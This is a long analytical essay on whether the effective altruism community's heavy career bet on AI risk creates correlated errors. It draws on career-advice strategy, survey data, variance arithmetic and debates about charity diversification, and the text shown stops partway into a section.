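# Correlated Error When a Whole Community Bets Its Careers on AI Risk

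## The community, its career advice and how much of it points to AI

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out which uses of their time and money help others most, and to act on the answer. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the movement as a meeting of three interests: reasoning better, giving more effectively, and making sure that human civilisation thrives. Members usually speak of "the community", meaning everyone who takes part, including organisations.

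Much of what the community does is unrelated to artificial intelligence. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists bed nets, malaria medicine, vitamin A and payments to families who vaccinate their babies. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that this kind of giving has saved about 340,000 lives, mostly of young children in poor countries. Other members have worked on lead in paint, on pesticide bans that prevent suicides, and on cash grants to the very poor.

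The interest in AI also goes back a long way. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do, though definitions vary. By 2005 its staff had turned to the dangers of AGI. Campos and Schiff trace the institute's ideas through mailing lists and the blog LessWrong into effective altruism. They also report a complaint that the field that grew up around those ideas is close to a monoculture. If the complaint is fair, people in the field could easily share the same mistakes, because they learned the subject from the same few writers.

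### How members choose a cause

The community's best-known source of career advice is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a website, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advising. 80,000 Hours (2025) reports that it holds about 1,400 advising calls a year and lists about 5,000 jobs. In the 2024 EA Survey of community members, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a larger share than for anything else. When asked what had most influenced their ability to do good, 34% mentioned it, and only personal connections were mentioned more often. Half of the respondents had first got involved by the age of 24, when it is still easy to change career direction.

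To compare causes, 80,000 Hours and most of the community use a test with three parts. Scale (or importance) is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is how much of the problem extra work would solve. Neglectedness is how few people are already on it. A common way to write the test makes the parts multiply:

good done per extra person = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more people) × (% by which one extra person increases the workforce)

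The factors are written this way so that the middle units cancel. The last factor is large when a field is tiny and shrinks as the field grows, so a cause can pass the test one year and do much worse a few years later without becoming less important.

The career advice relies on two ideas, expected value and marginal impact. Expected value is the average of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Marginal impact is the difference one more person makes, given everyone already working on the problem. In an invented example, a disaster would kill a million people, and 100 researchers have together cut its probability from 10% to 8%. In expectation they have saved 20,000 lives, or 200 each. Because they have already made the obvious improvements, one more researcher would cut the probability by only another 0.005 percentage points, saving 50 lives in expectation. Someone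 deciding whether to join should consider that figure rather than the average of 200. If the same person could instead save 30 lives almost for certain by working at a health charity, expected value would still favour the research, even though their work there would almost certainly not affect whether the disaster happens.

Suppose the estimate of the danger was ten times too high, and the researcher's effect on it is also ten times smaller. The research job is then worth 5 expected lives, while the charity job is still worth 30. One person who made this error alone would have lost 25 expected lives, a regrettable but small loss. The error becomes a serious problem when several hundred people took the estimate from the same source.

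80,000 Hours does not apply any of this mechanically. In its current strategy 80,000 Hours (2026) treats expected value as an important and underrated guide to uncertainty, says it does not take the calculations literally, and rules out breaking ordinary moral constraints in pursuit of a bigger total. Still, its case for AI maps onto the test almost line by line. On scale, advanced AI could lead to human extinction or to humanity losing control of its own future. On neglectedness, only a few thousand people work on the issue, against millions on conventional social problems. On tractability, laws and norms around AI are still forming, so people can shape them. The strategy adds an estimate of timing: AI that can do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks, such as scientific research or running a business, will likely exist by 2040 and perhaps much sooner. (The organisation chose a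 deliberately conservative date there, to keep the document from ageing.)

### What 80,000 Hours changed in 2025

80,000 Hours has ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but it spread its own effort over many causes until it decided to narrow its focus in early 2025. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* commits the organisation's proactive effort to helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. It gives three reasons: AGI could plausibly arrive much sooner than most of the organisation's staff would have predicted five years earlier, there is a window to influence the outcome before laws and norms are settled, and 80,000 Hours is well placed to help more people use that window.

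80,000 Hours still keeps its old articles and podcasts on other causes online, lists jobs outside AI (with a higher bar), and counts work on pandemics or nuclear weapons as in scope where it would help the arrival of AGI go better. It also says it does not think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. But it has given up nearly all new research into careers outside AI, along with some of its general community building, and it accepts that those areas will be more neglected as a result. It refers readers interested in them to smaller advisers such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. For job listings in global health, climate and animal welfare, staff now rely more on outside evaluators and expect to miss some of the less established employers.

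The organisation acknowledges that it is "taking a bet" that might not pay off, but writes that the bet is right in expectation.

One member of the community's online forum was saddened by the announcement and argued that new and smaller projects could not, in the short term, replace a career adviser for many causes that had thirteen years of refinement, search rankings and trust behind it. The member wanted 80,000 Hours to launch the AGI work under a separate name. 80,000 Hours replied that the risks to the wider community were real, but that the decision was about what to do with the staff and website it already had, and that the site did not convey how urgent its staff thought AI was. Another commenter, untanglerfish, asked the organisation to state the conditions under which it would reverse the change.

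One of the three reasons has since changed slightly. Until January 2026 the announcement referred to AGI "by 2030"; it now refers to the next decade. 80,000 Hours explains in a note that it considers AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, but gives neither period more than a 50% chance. Keeping the same strategy is defensible, since a delay of a few years does not obviously make the work less worthwhile and might give it more time to have an effect. Still, people who focus almost entirely on this subject
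 revised a central premise in under a year.

All the newer material also points to AI. The 2026 strategy names three groups of problems as the most pressing in the world by a considerable margin: AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, and biological risks that AI makes worse. It describes 80,000 Hours as cause-neutral, meaning that the organisation would change its activities if it came to think another problem mattered more. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 reports a staff of 50 and a new edition of the career guide, with two added chapters on AI, due from a major publisher in May 2026. That same month Koehler (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring a lot right now*, advertised eight open positions and a plan to grow significantly within the year, with a preference for people who care about advanced AI going well. By September the website's menu, as shown on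 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, listed nine AI-focused career paths and eight others, and still included profiles of factory farming, global health and climate change.

The most recent public advice is a bit softer, perhaps because its audience is larger. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) says that switching to work on AI risk full-time is fantastic, but acknowledges that most people can't and offers them projects they can do alongside their existing commitments.

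### What members believe

That strategy is one adviser's recommendation. What the community's members believe and where they work can both differ widely from it, and from each other. Someone can rate AI as the top problem and stay in global health because they are good at it. Someone else can take a job in AI safety on 80,000 Hours' advice without ever having considered themselves part of effective altruism.

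The best evidence on the community's beliefs is the 2024 EA Survey, in which about 1,850 people rated how much of the community's resources each cause should get, from none to "top priority". Of these, 35% rated AI risk a top priority, 30% global health and poverty, 21% animal welfare and 15% biosecurity. Respondents could give more than one cause the top rating. If near-top ratings are included, AI risk and global health tie at around 70%.

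The survey also asked people to divide the community's resources among broad groups of causes. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports that respondents gave an average of 35.0% to "longtermist" causes (those that matter mainly for the far future, including global catastrophic risks), 36.6% to near-term causes that help people, 24.3% to near-term causes that help animals and 10.0% to everything else. These averages add up to about 106%, so the decimals aren't reliable. AI is only part of the longtermist share, which also includes pandemics and nuclear war.

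Respondents who described themselves as highly engaged gave more to longtermist causes and much less to near-term human ones than less engaged respondents did. Engagement predicted people's priorities better than age, gender or anything else the researchers tested. In a smaller survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 people who attended a meeting of community leaders answered a similar question.

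| Who answered (2024) | Longtermist causes | Near-term human causes |
|---|---|---|
| Less engaged respondents | 29.7% | 45.8% |
| All respondents | 35.0% | 36.6% |
| Highly engaged respondents | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| 25 attendees of the leaders' forum | 45.2% | 22.6% |

So the closer people are to the centre, the more they favour the longtermist side. But when asked about specific causes, the leaders gave AI only 26.8% of the money on average, against 15.7% for global health and 14.7% for farm animals, and their individual answers for AI ranged from about 5% to about 45%. They leaned slightly against promoting AI safety more than the community's other ideas, and agreement with that proposal had dropped since the year before. This is weak evidence about leaders in general, because the sample was only 25 people and the organisers had picked them with questions of branding and funding in mind.

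Both surveys also predate the shift at 80,000 Hours. AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since the survey first included them, and it would be surprising if two more years of AI progress had reversed that trend for AI. The 2024 numbers therefore probably underestimate how much members care about AI now. Still, they make it hard to argue that the community holds a single view. The average respondent neither agreed nor disagreed with being risk neutral, which is an important question in the dispute over spreading people out.

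### Where people work

AI safety work covers technical research, policy work and support jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. According to a September 2025 tally of organisations, about 600 full-time-equivalent staff work on the technical side, at 68 active organisations, and about 500 on the non-technical side, at 45. The total of about 1,100 is up from about 400 in 2022.

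The tally leaves out university researchers and company staff who do relevant work without the label, and a member of one university centre on the list said the centre's figure was far too low. It also overcounts some of the broader policy institutes, where many staff work on other questions. The omissions look like the bigger problem, and "a few thousand", the figure in 80,000 Hours' 2026 strategy, is probably closer to the true number today. The field also takes in many new people for its size. AI safety research fellowships are expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026 alone, though some will leave for other work.

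Nobody has a membership list for the community, so any estimate of the share who work on AI safety is a guess. This one assumes a round figure of 10,000 people active in effective altruism. If the tally of 1,100 AI safety workers is right and half of them belong to the community, about 5% of members work on AI safety. If the true figure is 3,000 and all of them belong, the share is 30%. But surely not all of them belong. Olvera observes that many people now join AI safety because they care about AI, with no particular interest in effective altruism, and that the field is becoming a separate movement with its own recruitment. A share between a tenth and a fifth seems a reasonable guess, but it is too uncertain to rely on.

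If that is about right, most of the community has not bet its careers on AI, and claims that everyone is moving into one cause are exaggerated. The share going into AI is probably a good deal higher among people choosing a career this year, because they read the current advice and the cause it recommends has the fastest-growing set of jobs. Workforces change much more slowly than advice can, so the recommendations of 2025 and 2026 will affect where people work for many years.

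Those recommendations, and many of the individual decisions that follow them, depend on the same assessment of how large the risks from AI are, when AGI will arrive and how far extra work can reduce those risks. How would the community's total impact change if that assessment were wrong?

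## What makes an error correlated, and what correlation changes

Errors are independent when knowing that one person is wrong gives no clue about whether anyone else is. They are correlated when a shared cause leads many people to be wrong together, which makes their mistakes less likely to cancel out.

The usual illustration of independent errors, from 1907, is a set of guesses at the weight of an ox at a country fair. The individual guesses were inaccurate, but their average came very close. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* explains that averaging works when the guesses are independent and fall evenly on both sides of the right answer. If everyone had read a sign overstating the weight by 100 pounds, the average would have been about 100 pounds too high, however many people entered. Heavily correlated judgments tend to land on the same side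 of the truth, so averaging them helps little even in a large crowd, according to *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*.

Careers work in a similar way, with the good people do in place of their guesses.

### The arithmetic

Imagine 1,000 people who each do one unit of good if the assumption behind their work holds, and none if it fails. Each assumption has a probability of one half. The expected total is 500, and the question is how far from 500 the actual total is likely to land. Statisticians measure this with the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If every pair of results is equally correlated, then

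variance of the total = N s² [1 + (N − 1) r]

N is the number of people, and s is the standard deviation of one person's result (the square root of its variance). Here each result is 0 or 1 and the mean is 0.5, so s is 0.5 and s² is 0.25. The correlation between any two people's results is r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. *Bienaymé's identity* (Gundersen, 2024) gives the general version, where each pair can have its own correlation.

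The bracket comes from counting pairs. The individual variances add up to N s². Each person also pairs with N − 1 others, and each of these N(N − 1) pairings adds r s². With 1,000 people there are 999,000 pairings and only 1,000 individual terms, so even a small r has a large effect.

| Correlation (r) | Expected total | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
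| 0 | 500 | 16 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 500 | 52 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 159 | 10 |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 1 |

If the assumptions are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 450 and 550. If everyone shares one assumption, the total will be either 1,000 or zero, with equal probability.

The last column divides N by the bracket, which gives the size of an independent group whose total would be equally unpredictable relative to its mean. As N grows, this number approaches a limit of 1/r. At r = 0.1, doubling the community to 2,000 people would double the expected good, but the community would still be about as unpredictable as ten independent people. The same limit applies to pooled opinions. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and *A Generative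 Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives the 1/r ceiling for experts who are all equally correlated. The same bracket also applies to medical trials that assign whole clinics to a treatment. With 1,000 patients per clinic and a correlation of just 0.01, *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that standard errors are about 3.3 times as large as for unrelated patients.

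The standard deviation does not settle how likely a disaster is, because very different communities can have an r of about 0.1:

- Ten groups of 100 people each rely on an assumption of their own. The chance that everyone fails is 1 in 1,024.
- About 316 people share one assumption and the other 684 are independent. The total will be near 658 or near 342, and it is practically never zero.
- There is a 90% chance that all 1,000 people are independent, and a 10% chance that they all depend on one thing that nobody has noticed. The chance of zero is 5%.

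The case with 316 people suggests that if a share f of the community relies on one assumption and everyone else is independent, the average correlation is about f². If between a tenth and a fifth of members work on AI safety, as guessed in the previous section, r would be between 0.01 and 0.04 and the standard deviation between about 52 and 101, or three to six times the figure for full independence. This probably understates the dependence on AI, since the example assumes that everyone can do the same amount of good. If a fifth of the members worked on AI and each could do ten units of good, while everyone else could do one, the AI work would make up about 71% of the expected total.

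### The mean stays where it is

The expected total is 500 in every row of the table, because correlation does not change how averages add up. A person who ranks options by expected good alone therefore has no reason yet to prefer the independent community. Correlation matters only if the person cares about the spread, as a risk-averse person does, or if something else in the model is not linear, for example because each extra person in a cause adds less than the one before.

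*Uncorrelated Bets*, a post on the community's forum, urged members to copy investors who prefer bets that don't all fail at once. One commenter replied that investors can reinvest their winnings, whereas most of the returns on altruistic bets go straight to the people they help. On this view, the community should take the bets with the highest expected value, except when it is trying to grow its own resources. Another commenter thought that exception was large, because people and reputation do compound. The first commenter is right about the arithmetic.

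But the expected total is 500 only if one half is the right probability. If the assumptions had only a one-in-ten chance of holding, the expected total would be 100, with or without correlation. Overestimating the odds and having correlated results are therefore separate problems, but they often occur together because people who get their estimate from the same source tend to overestimate by the same amount.

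Results can be correlated because people relied on the same evidence, because their projects need the same thing to go right, or because they depend on the same money or reputation.

### Shared evidence and deference

A good test case is a modelling mistake at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates each AI model's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a human would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. It does this by fitting a curve that relates success rates to task length. Until March 2026 the fitting method included a term that penalised steep curves, which made the curves slightly too shallow and the horizons of the strongest models too long. Fixing this cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*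 (2026). Everyone who had used the figures for recent models had been wrong in the same direction, however carefully they had reasoned from them.

That mistake was not very important. METR's long-run trend is one doubling every six or seven months, so a 20% cut moves a forecast by only about two months. Uncertainty about the shape of the trend matters a lot more. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the data about equally well, but one puts the arrival of a 125-year time horizon between mid-2031 and late 2033, and another between mid-2028 and early 2032. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the main researchers behind the time horizon measurements writes that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The post also notes that a single, poorly known parameter in the AI Futures model, a prominent timelines forecast, can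 move the predicted date of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. People who extrapolate from the same data all share this uncertainty, and if they also copy each other's choice of curve, they may not notice it.

A shared error can also make people too cautious. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that began with METR's trend, which implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. The author raised the estimate to 24 hours in case progress had sped up, but that was still too low.

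Deference spreads errors even among people who never look at the data. Clarke (2022) suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that everything the community knew about timelines came from perhaps ten people, while members treated each other's views as independent. If Ann gets her date from Ben, and Carl gets his from Ann, then Ben may hear Carl's date and become more confident in his own, even though no new evidence has come in. One commenter added that technical reasons can make this harder to spot, because people think they are weighing an argument when they are mostly trusting the person who made it.

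Clarke's figure of ten was a guess. In a survey on the subject that October, 91 forum users most often said they deferred to themselves or to one researcher, Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as anyone else. The true amount of deference was probably higher than reported, because the respondents chose to take part and having your own view carries some prestige.

A person with no time to study AI will usually get a better estimate by deferring to a good forecaster than by making up their own. *Ingroup Deference* suggests that the community was arguably ahead of most people on Covid and AI progress, which would be a reason to trust it. But deference that improves each person's estimate can still make the group's errors more alike. One forecaster in the discussion of *Broad timelines* tries to limit this by stating probabilities closer to their own view than to the one they reach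 after listening to others.

### Shared conditions for success

People can also fail together when their forecasts differ. *Broad timelines* quotes a forecaster who gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years but would still aim work at the early dates. The forecaster argues that short timelines offer more leverage because fewer people have prepared for them, the situation has had less time to change, and the danger is greater. Someone who expects AGI in 2045 could accept this argument and take a job that is useful only if AGI arrives by 2030, and a colleague who expects it in 2029 might choose the same job. If AGI comes late, both will have achieved little. A wide range of opinions about timelines is therefore poor evidence that the community has spread its career bets.

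People can disagree sharply about AI and still fail for the same reason. Suppose one person studies the inner workings of models because she fears that they will seek power. Another designs security rules because he thinks the real danger is theft by criminals. A third considers both worries overblown and writes standards for testing medical AI. They read different authors, have different funders and dislike each other's politics. But all three projects need AI companies to adopt methods developed by outsiders, and all three fail if the companies stop doing so.

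Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies remain open to outside methods, and that if they do, each project has an independent 80% chance of working. Each project then has a 40% chance overall. If the projects were independent, the chance of all three failing would be about 22%. With the shared condition it is just over 50%, and the correlation between any two results is about 0.67. More debate among the people choosing the projects would change these figures only if it led one of them to choose a project that could succeed without the companies.

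Three backup pumps are much safer than one unless they all run on the same power supply. Similarly, birds in a flock can correct each other's small errors of direction, but a crosswind could push all of them off course together. *The wisdom of crowds emerges in flocks of thousands of migrating songbirds* tested for this effect and found no strong evidence of it, so a shared condition does not always do measurable damage. A shared error matters more when it is large compared with the individual errors that cancel out.

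### Shared money and reputation

Projects based on different beliefs and with different conditions for success can still have the same funder. A charity's bed nets prevent malaria whether or not AGI arrives, and a group that studies AI models might succeed in a year when the nets don't reach their villages. If one donor funds both and loses a fortune, both may have to lay off staff in the same month.

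A community can easily reduce one kind of correlation while adding to another. In the comments on *Uncorrelated Bets*, someone who worked on climate grants at Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors, praised the FTX Future Fund. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had set up a separate fund instead of adding money to Open Philanthropy, the community's largest funder, and the fund let many outside people choose grants. According to the comment, avoiding heavily correlated bets was an important motive. The fund probably did bring more varied judgment to grantmaking. But all the grant money came from Bankman-Fried's fortune, and FTX collapsed in November 2022. Another commenter had complained that too much of the community's money came from technology and cryptocurrency, but had also proposed producing five more people like Bankman-Fried to cover other causes.

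Reputation can also connect projects that don't share a funder. A donor who first hears of effective altruism as the movement that was wrong about AI may trust its health charities less, even though the evidence for bed nets hasn't changed. This reputational spillover can reduce the good done by people who never worked on AI or believed the forecast. In the 1,000-person example, the assumption shared by a fifth of the community would then affect some of the results of the other four fifths. One commenter on *Uncorrelated Bets* thought that most decisions by members affect the movement's reputation, but doubted that most organisations include this in their cost-benefit estimates.

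## The argument that each person should choose the highest expected value

The full argument for ignoring what the rest of the community is betting on has five premises:

1. Linearity: good is what counts, and twice as much good is twice as good.
2. Smallness: one career is too small to change how much the next person in a cause can achieve.
3. Fixed choices: other people will do the same work whatever this person decides.
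4. Unbiased estimates: the person's estimates may be wrong, but they don't systematically favour some options over others.
5. No later effects: the choice doesn't change what the community can do in future.

If all five hold, each person should take the option with the highest expected value. Nobody should diversify, for example by dividing their working years among several causes or by taking their second-best job because the community has too few people doing it. The argument still allows people to work on different causes, since a nurse and a programmer will often have different best options, and to switch when they learn something new.

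### From one charity to one career

The argument was first made about money. In *Giving your all*, an article for the online magazine Slate, Landsburg (1997) argued that people who care only about the recipients should give everything to one charity, provided that their gifts are small compared with the charity. A donor might plan to give $100 to the aid organisation CARE today and $100 to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If they then heard that a stranger was giving CARE $100 today, they probably wouldn't switch their first gift to the cancer charity. But if the stranger's $100 doesn't make CARE a worse choice, the donor's own $100 doesn't either, so their second gift should also go to CARE. Similarly, someone who wouldn't leave AI safety work when a stranger joins the field has no reason to leave just because they have already worked in it for a few years.

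The mathematics is short. Let U be the total good done, which depends on the resources x, y and z in three causes. A person has a fixed amount C to divide among them, and adds Δx, Δy and Δz. If C is small, then

change in U ≈ (∂U/∂x) Δx + (∂U/∂y) Δy + (∂U/∂z) Δz

Each ∂U term is the good that one more unit of resources does in that cause. If the three terms are 5, 4 and 3, every hour moved from the first cause to the second loses one unit of good, whether it is the first hour moved or the last, so all of C should go to the cause with the largest term.

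*The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof along these lines and extends it to donations of time, but warns that people more often get personal satisfaction from how they spend their time. The proof needs U to change smoothly. An applicant usually doesn't know how many others will join, so the expected value of joining can change smoothly even if a group can't open until it has ten staff. If the number of others is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 19, the applicant has a 1 in 20 chance of being the tenth member, and joining is worth a twentieth of what the group would achieve by opening.

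The argument still applies when people are unsure which option is best. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, considers a donor with $200 and two charities, where each $100 does either one or two units of good. Suppose the chance of the better result is 60% for charity A and 50% for charity B. Giving everything to A does 3.2 units of good in expectation, giving everything to B does 3.0, and splitting the money equally does 3.1. Splitting can never beat giving everything to the better charity, because its expected value is the average of the two. The chance that both charities get the worse result together doesn't affect any of these expected values.

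### How small is small enough?

Suppose, as a rough model, that the good done by one more person in a field is inversely proportional to the number already there. Someone who joins a field of 1,100 people, the size of AI safety in the September 2025 tally, then lowers the value of the next recruit by only about 0.09%. If AI safety work were 5% better than the next-best cause, it would take about 55 recruits to erase that lead. In a team of five, however, a sixth person lowers the value of the next recruit by 17%. Tomasik (2013) similarly advises donors not to diversify among large charities that can easily expand, but to do so among small start-ups, where returns fall quickly and donors can learn from backing several projects.

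Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, agrees with Landsburg about simplified cases. He accepts that in more realistic cases a donor can have good reasons to support several charities while still maximising expected good, but he argues that the most persuasive of these reasons apply more to large grant-making institutions than to typical individuals. He also rejects risk aversion on behalf of others, which Buchak defends. In one of his exceptions, as Buchak reports it, one charity diagnoses a disease and another cures it, so gifts to one change what the other can achieve. This gives a foundation a reason to fund both, but a donor with $200 would hardly change the number of patients waiting for a cure and should still pick whichever charity needs the money more.

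A career adviser such as 80,000 Hours is the closest equivalent to a large grant-maker. It could change the returns in a small field even if none of the people it advises could do so alone.

### Which premise each objection denies

| Premise | Objections that deny it |
|---|---|
| Linearity | Altruists may reasonably be risk averse. |
| Smallness | People who follow the same advice are large when taken together. |
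| Fixed choices | Other people are reacting to the same advice, or to each other. |
| Unbiased estimates | The option that looks best is often the one with the most flattering error, and people who share an assessment share its bias. |
| No later effects | Skills may not transfer to another cause, a failed prediction may damage the community's reputation, and other causes may lose expertise or funding that is hard to rebuild. |

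The table omits the mere possibility that the shared assessment of AI risk is wrong, because someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of this should already have included it in the expected value. An error defeats the argument only if people have failed to allow for it or if it does damage beyond the lost work.

Morale is another later effect. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* notes that even risk-neutral donors can become demoralised when they learn that their gifts did much less than expected. Snowden (2015), in an earlier paper on whether altruists should split their donations, accepts that donors may reasonably be somewhat risk-averse in the short term to stay motivated to give. Morale probably matters more in careers, because ten years of work that turned out to be useless would be harder to accept than ten years of such donations.

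One early reply to Landsburg questioned an assumption that isn't on the list, that the total is fixed. Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, imagines giving his whole $1,000 budget to cancer research in January. An earthquake then hits Honduras, and he finds another $500 to give. If the second cause draws money that would otherwise have gone on rent or coffee, the two causes weren't competing for the same money. This is a fair point about donations, but it applies much less to careers, because people can give more money than they planned but can't add a second working life.

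Landsburg suspected that people who split their gifts were after their own satisfaction. Null tested this with 200 real donors, who divided a gift between a charity they already supported and several international development charities. Most gave to more than one development charity, even when these had similar missions and different matching rates. They gave up matching funds worth 25% of their gifts. About two-thirds of those who split their gifts did so for the personal satisfaction of giving, as Landsburg suspected. The rest seemed to be risk averse about how much good their gifts would do. It would be unfair to call that vanity, since they may simply reject the assumption that a gift's value rises in proportion to the good it does.

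### Why the comparison with investors fails

*Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* is a debate about whether people trying to do good should diversify, as investors do. Ozy compares a society of altruists to an investor who buys many stocks because nobody knows which will do best, but still thinks that most individuals should give to one charity. Scott replies with two gambles. In the first, you have a 66% chance of multiplying your salary by ten and a 33% chance of losing all of it, with no savings or safety net. Most people would refuse, because being ten times richer wouldn't make up for the risk of starving. In the second, a disease infects 100,000 people a year and doctors save 10,000 of them. A new approach has a 66% chance of saving all 100,000 and a 33% chance of saving nobody. Scott thinks it is clearly right to take this second gamble, which would save about 66,000 people on average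 (Scott's post gives 56,000, which looks like a slip).

The gambles differ because each extra dollar adds less to an investor's own welfare. The first dollars pay for food and the last ones for luxuries, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps. But the hundred-thousandth person saved has as much to gain as the first, and doesn't care which donor helped or whether that donor's other gifts succeeded. A donor who splits their money to be sure that at least some of it works is therefore insuring themselves against failure. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity?* (2013) accepts that the world should try many approaches to poverty, but concludes that each donor should give everything to whichever charity the overall mix most needs. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* also denies that altruists have the ordinary investor's incentive to diversify.

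The same reasoning can push altruists towards riskier jobs than they would choose for their own sake. 80,000 Hours' *Salary or startup?* argues for risky careers using the example of Sam, a well-paid Google engineer tempted to start a company that could easily fail. If Sam kept the money, the first million would matter far more to him than the tenth, but if he gave it to a large charity, the tenth might do nearly as much good as the first.

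The argument in *Uncorrelated Bets* depends instead on investors reinvesting their winnings. In its example, Tesla has a 95% chance each year of multiplying an investment by ten and a 5% chance of wiping it out. Google has an even chance of returning the money or doubling it. On average, Tesla multiplies the investment by 9.5 and Google by 1.5. But someone who puts everything into Tesla and reinvests the winnings every year has about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after 100 years.

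Now suppose a charity receives a new budget of one unit every year and spends it on work with the same odds. Over 100 years, always choosing the Tesla-like project would lead to about five failures and about 950 units of good, while always choosing the Google-like one would do about 150 units of good. A failure loses one year's good and doesn't affect the next year's budget, so the charity gains nothing by hedging. The investor is ruined only because the results multiply together, and they can't do that if a choice has no later effects.

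Even an investor who reinvests may need only a small hedge. Their money would grow fastest in the long run with about 94% in Tesla and 6% in Google, rebalanced each year. If Tesla's chance of success were 60% instead of 95%, its average return would still be four times Google's, but the best share for Tesla would drop to about 53%. So if the community's people and reputation compound, as one commenter on the post believed, the size of the hedge should depend heavily on how likely the main bet is to fail.

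### A thousand people follow the rule at once

Suppose 1,000 equally able people are choosing between two causes that nobody works on yet. When n people are already in a cause, one more adds 10 − 0.01n units of good in cause A, or 6 − 0.005n in cause B. An adviser correctly tells everyone that a person starting today would do 10 units of good in A and 6 in B. They all get this advice at the same time and choose A.

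The best allocation is 600 people in A and 400 in B, where one more person would add 4 units in either cause. If all 1,000 people choose A, the extra 400 add only 2 units each on average. They would have added 5 each in B, so the community loses 1,200 units, or 19% of what it could have achieved. If everyone then sees that A is full and moves to B at once, the result is even worse.

| How people choose | In A | In B | Total good |
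|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, on the same advice | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All switch at once after seeing the result | 0 | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| In four groups of 250, with new figures for each group | 750 | 250 | 6,031 |
| All at once, each with a 60% chance of choosing A | about 600 | about 400 | about 6,198 |
| One at a time, seeing all earlier choices | 600 | 400 | 6,200 |

(The totals treat people as a continuous quantity, which changes them by about 0.1% at most.)

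Everyone in this example was right about how important A is. The smallness premise also holds, since one person changes the value of the next person by at most a hundredth of a unit. The fixed-choices premise fails, because each person took the current numbers as given while 999 others were about to change them. A reader commenting on Ozy and Scott makes a similar point about a thousand investors who pool their money. If they think alike, nearly all of it could end up in Google.

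When people choose one at a time, the same rule gives the best allocation. The first 400 join A, because A is still better. After that, about one in three joins A and the others join B, which keeps the two causes equally good choices. None of them has to think about balance or take a second-best job. Giving What We Can expects donors to behave this way, filling one charity's funding gap and then moving on to the next. Scott agrees, arguing that anyone can look up a charity's budget online. He suggests that if people had to give without knowing what others were doing, each should divide their money in the proportions they hope everyone else will use.

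A career is hard to divide 60/40, but a person could choose at random with those odds. In the example, the community then loses only about 2 units out of 6,200, although someone has to know that 60% is the right figure. *Diversity In Giving* (2011) considers both splitting and randomising as answers to correlated donations, but favours letting an organisation like GiveWell pass the money on, since it can see which charities still have room for more. According to the post, overfunding was not a big problem at the time, because few donors followed the evaluators' advice. A career adviser could do a similar job by changing its recommendations as a field fills up. The result for groups of 250 suggests that even occasional updates would prevent most of the loss.

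Whether AI safety is overshooting depends on how quickly its returns fall. If each person who joined A lowered the value of the next by 0.001 units instead of 0.01, the thousandth would still add about 9 units, and all 1,000 would be right to join. Nobody has a good estimate of this rate for AI safety. People choosing careers also know less about each other's choices than donors do, because years can pass between deciding to enter a field and appearing in its staff counts. Someone who relied on the September 2025 tally would have missed the people due to finish research fellowships in 2026, who outnumber the staff it counted by about two to one. Many of them would be applying for the same jobs.

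## Whose portfolio should be balanced: the person's, the community's or the world's

Nora, an invented young doctor, has two job offers, one in AI safety policy and one with a malaria programme. She thinks the AI job would do slightly more good in expectation. But most of her friends took AI jobs for the same reasons, and she has heard that people should diversify.

Someone choosing between work on AI risk and work on malaria could get three different answers from the advice to diversify, depending on whose efforts she is supposed to spread out, even if her view of AI stays the same. If they are her own, she might give half her working life to each cause, or choose malaria because she would almost certainly help someone. If they are the community's, she should find out where other members work and fill the biggest gap. If they are the world's, she should also count the governments and aid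 agencies that fight malaria.

### The person

Splitting a career can't raise its expected good, as the previous section explained, but some people also care about having personally made a difference. Simnegar admits to this in *Fund Causes Open Phil Underfunds (Instead of Your Most Preferred Causes)*, a post on the community's forum. This concern favours less risky choices.

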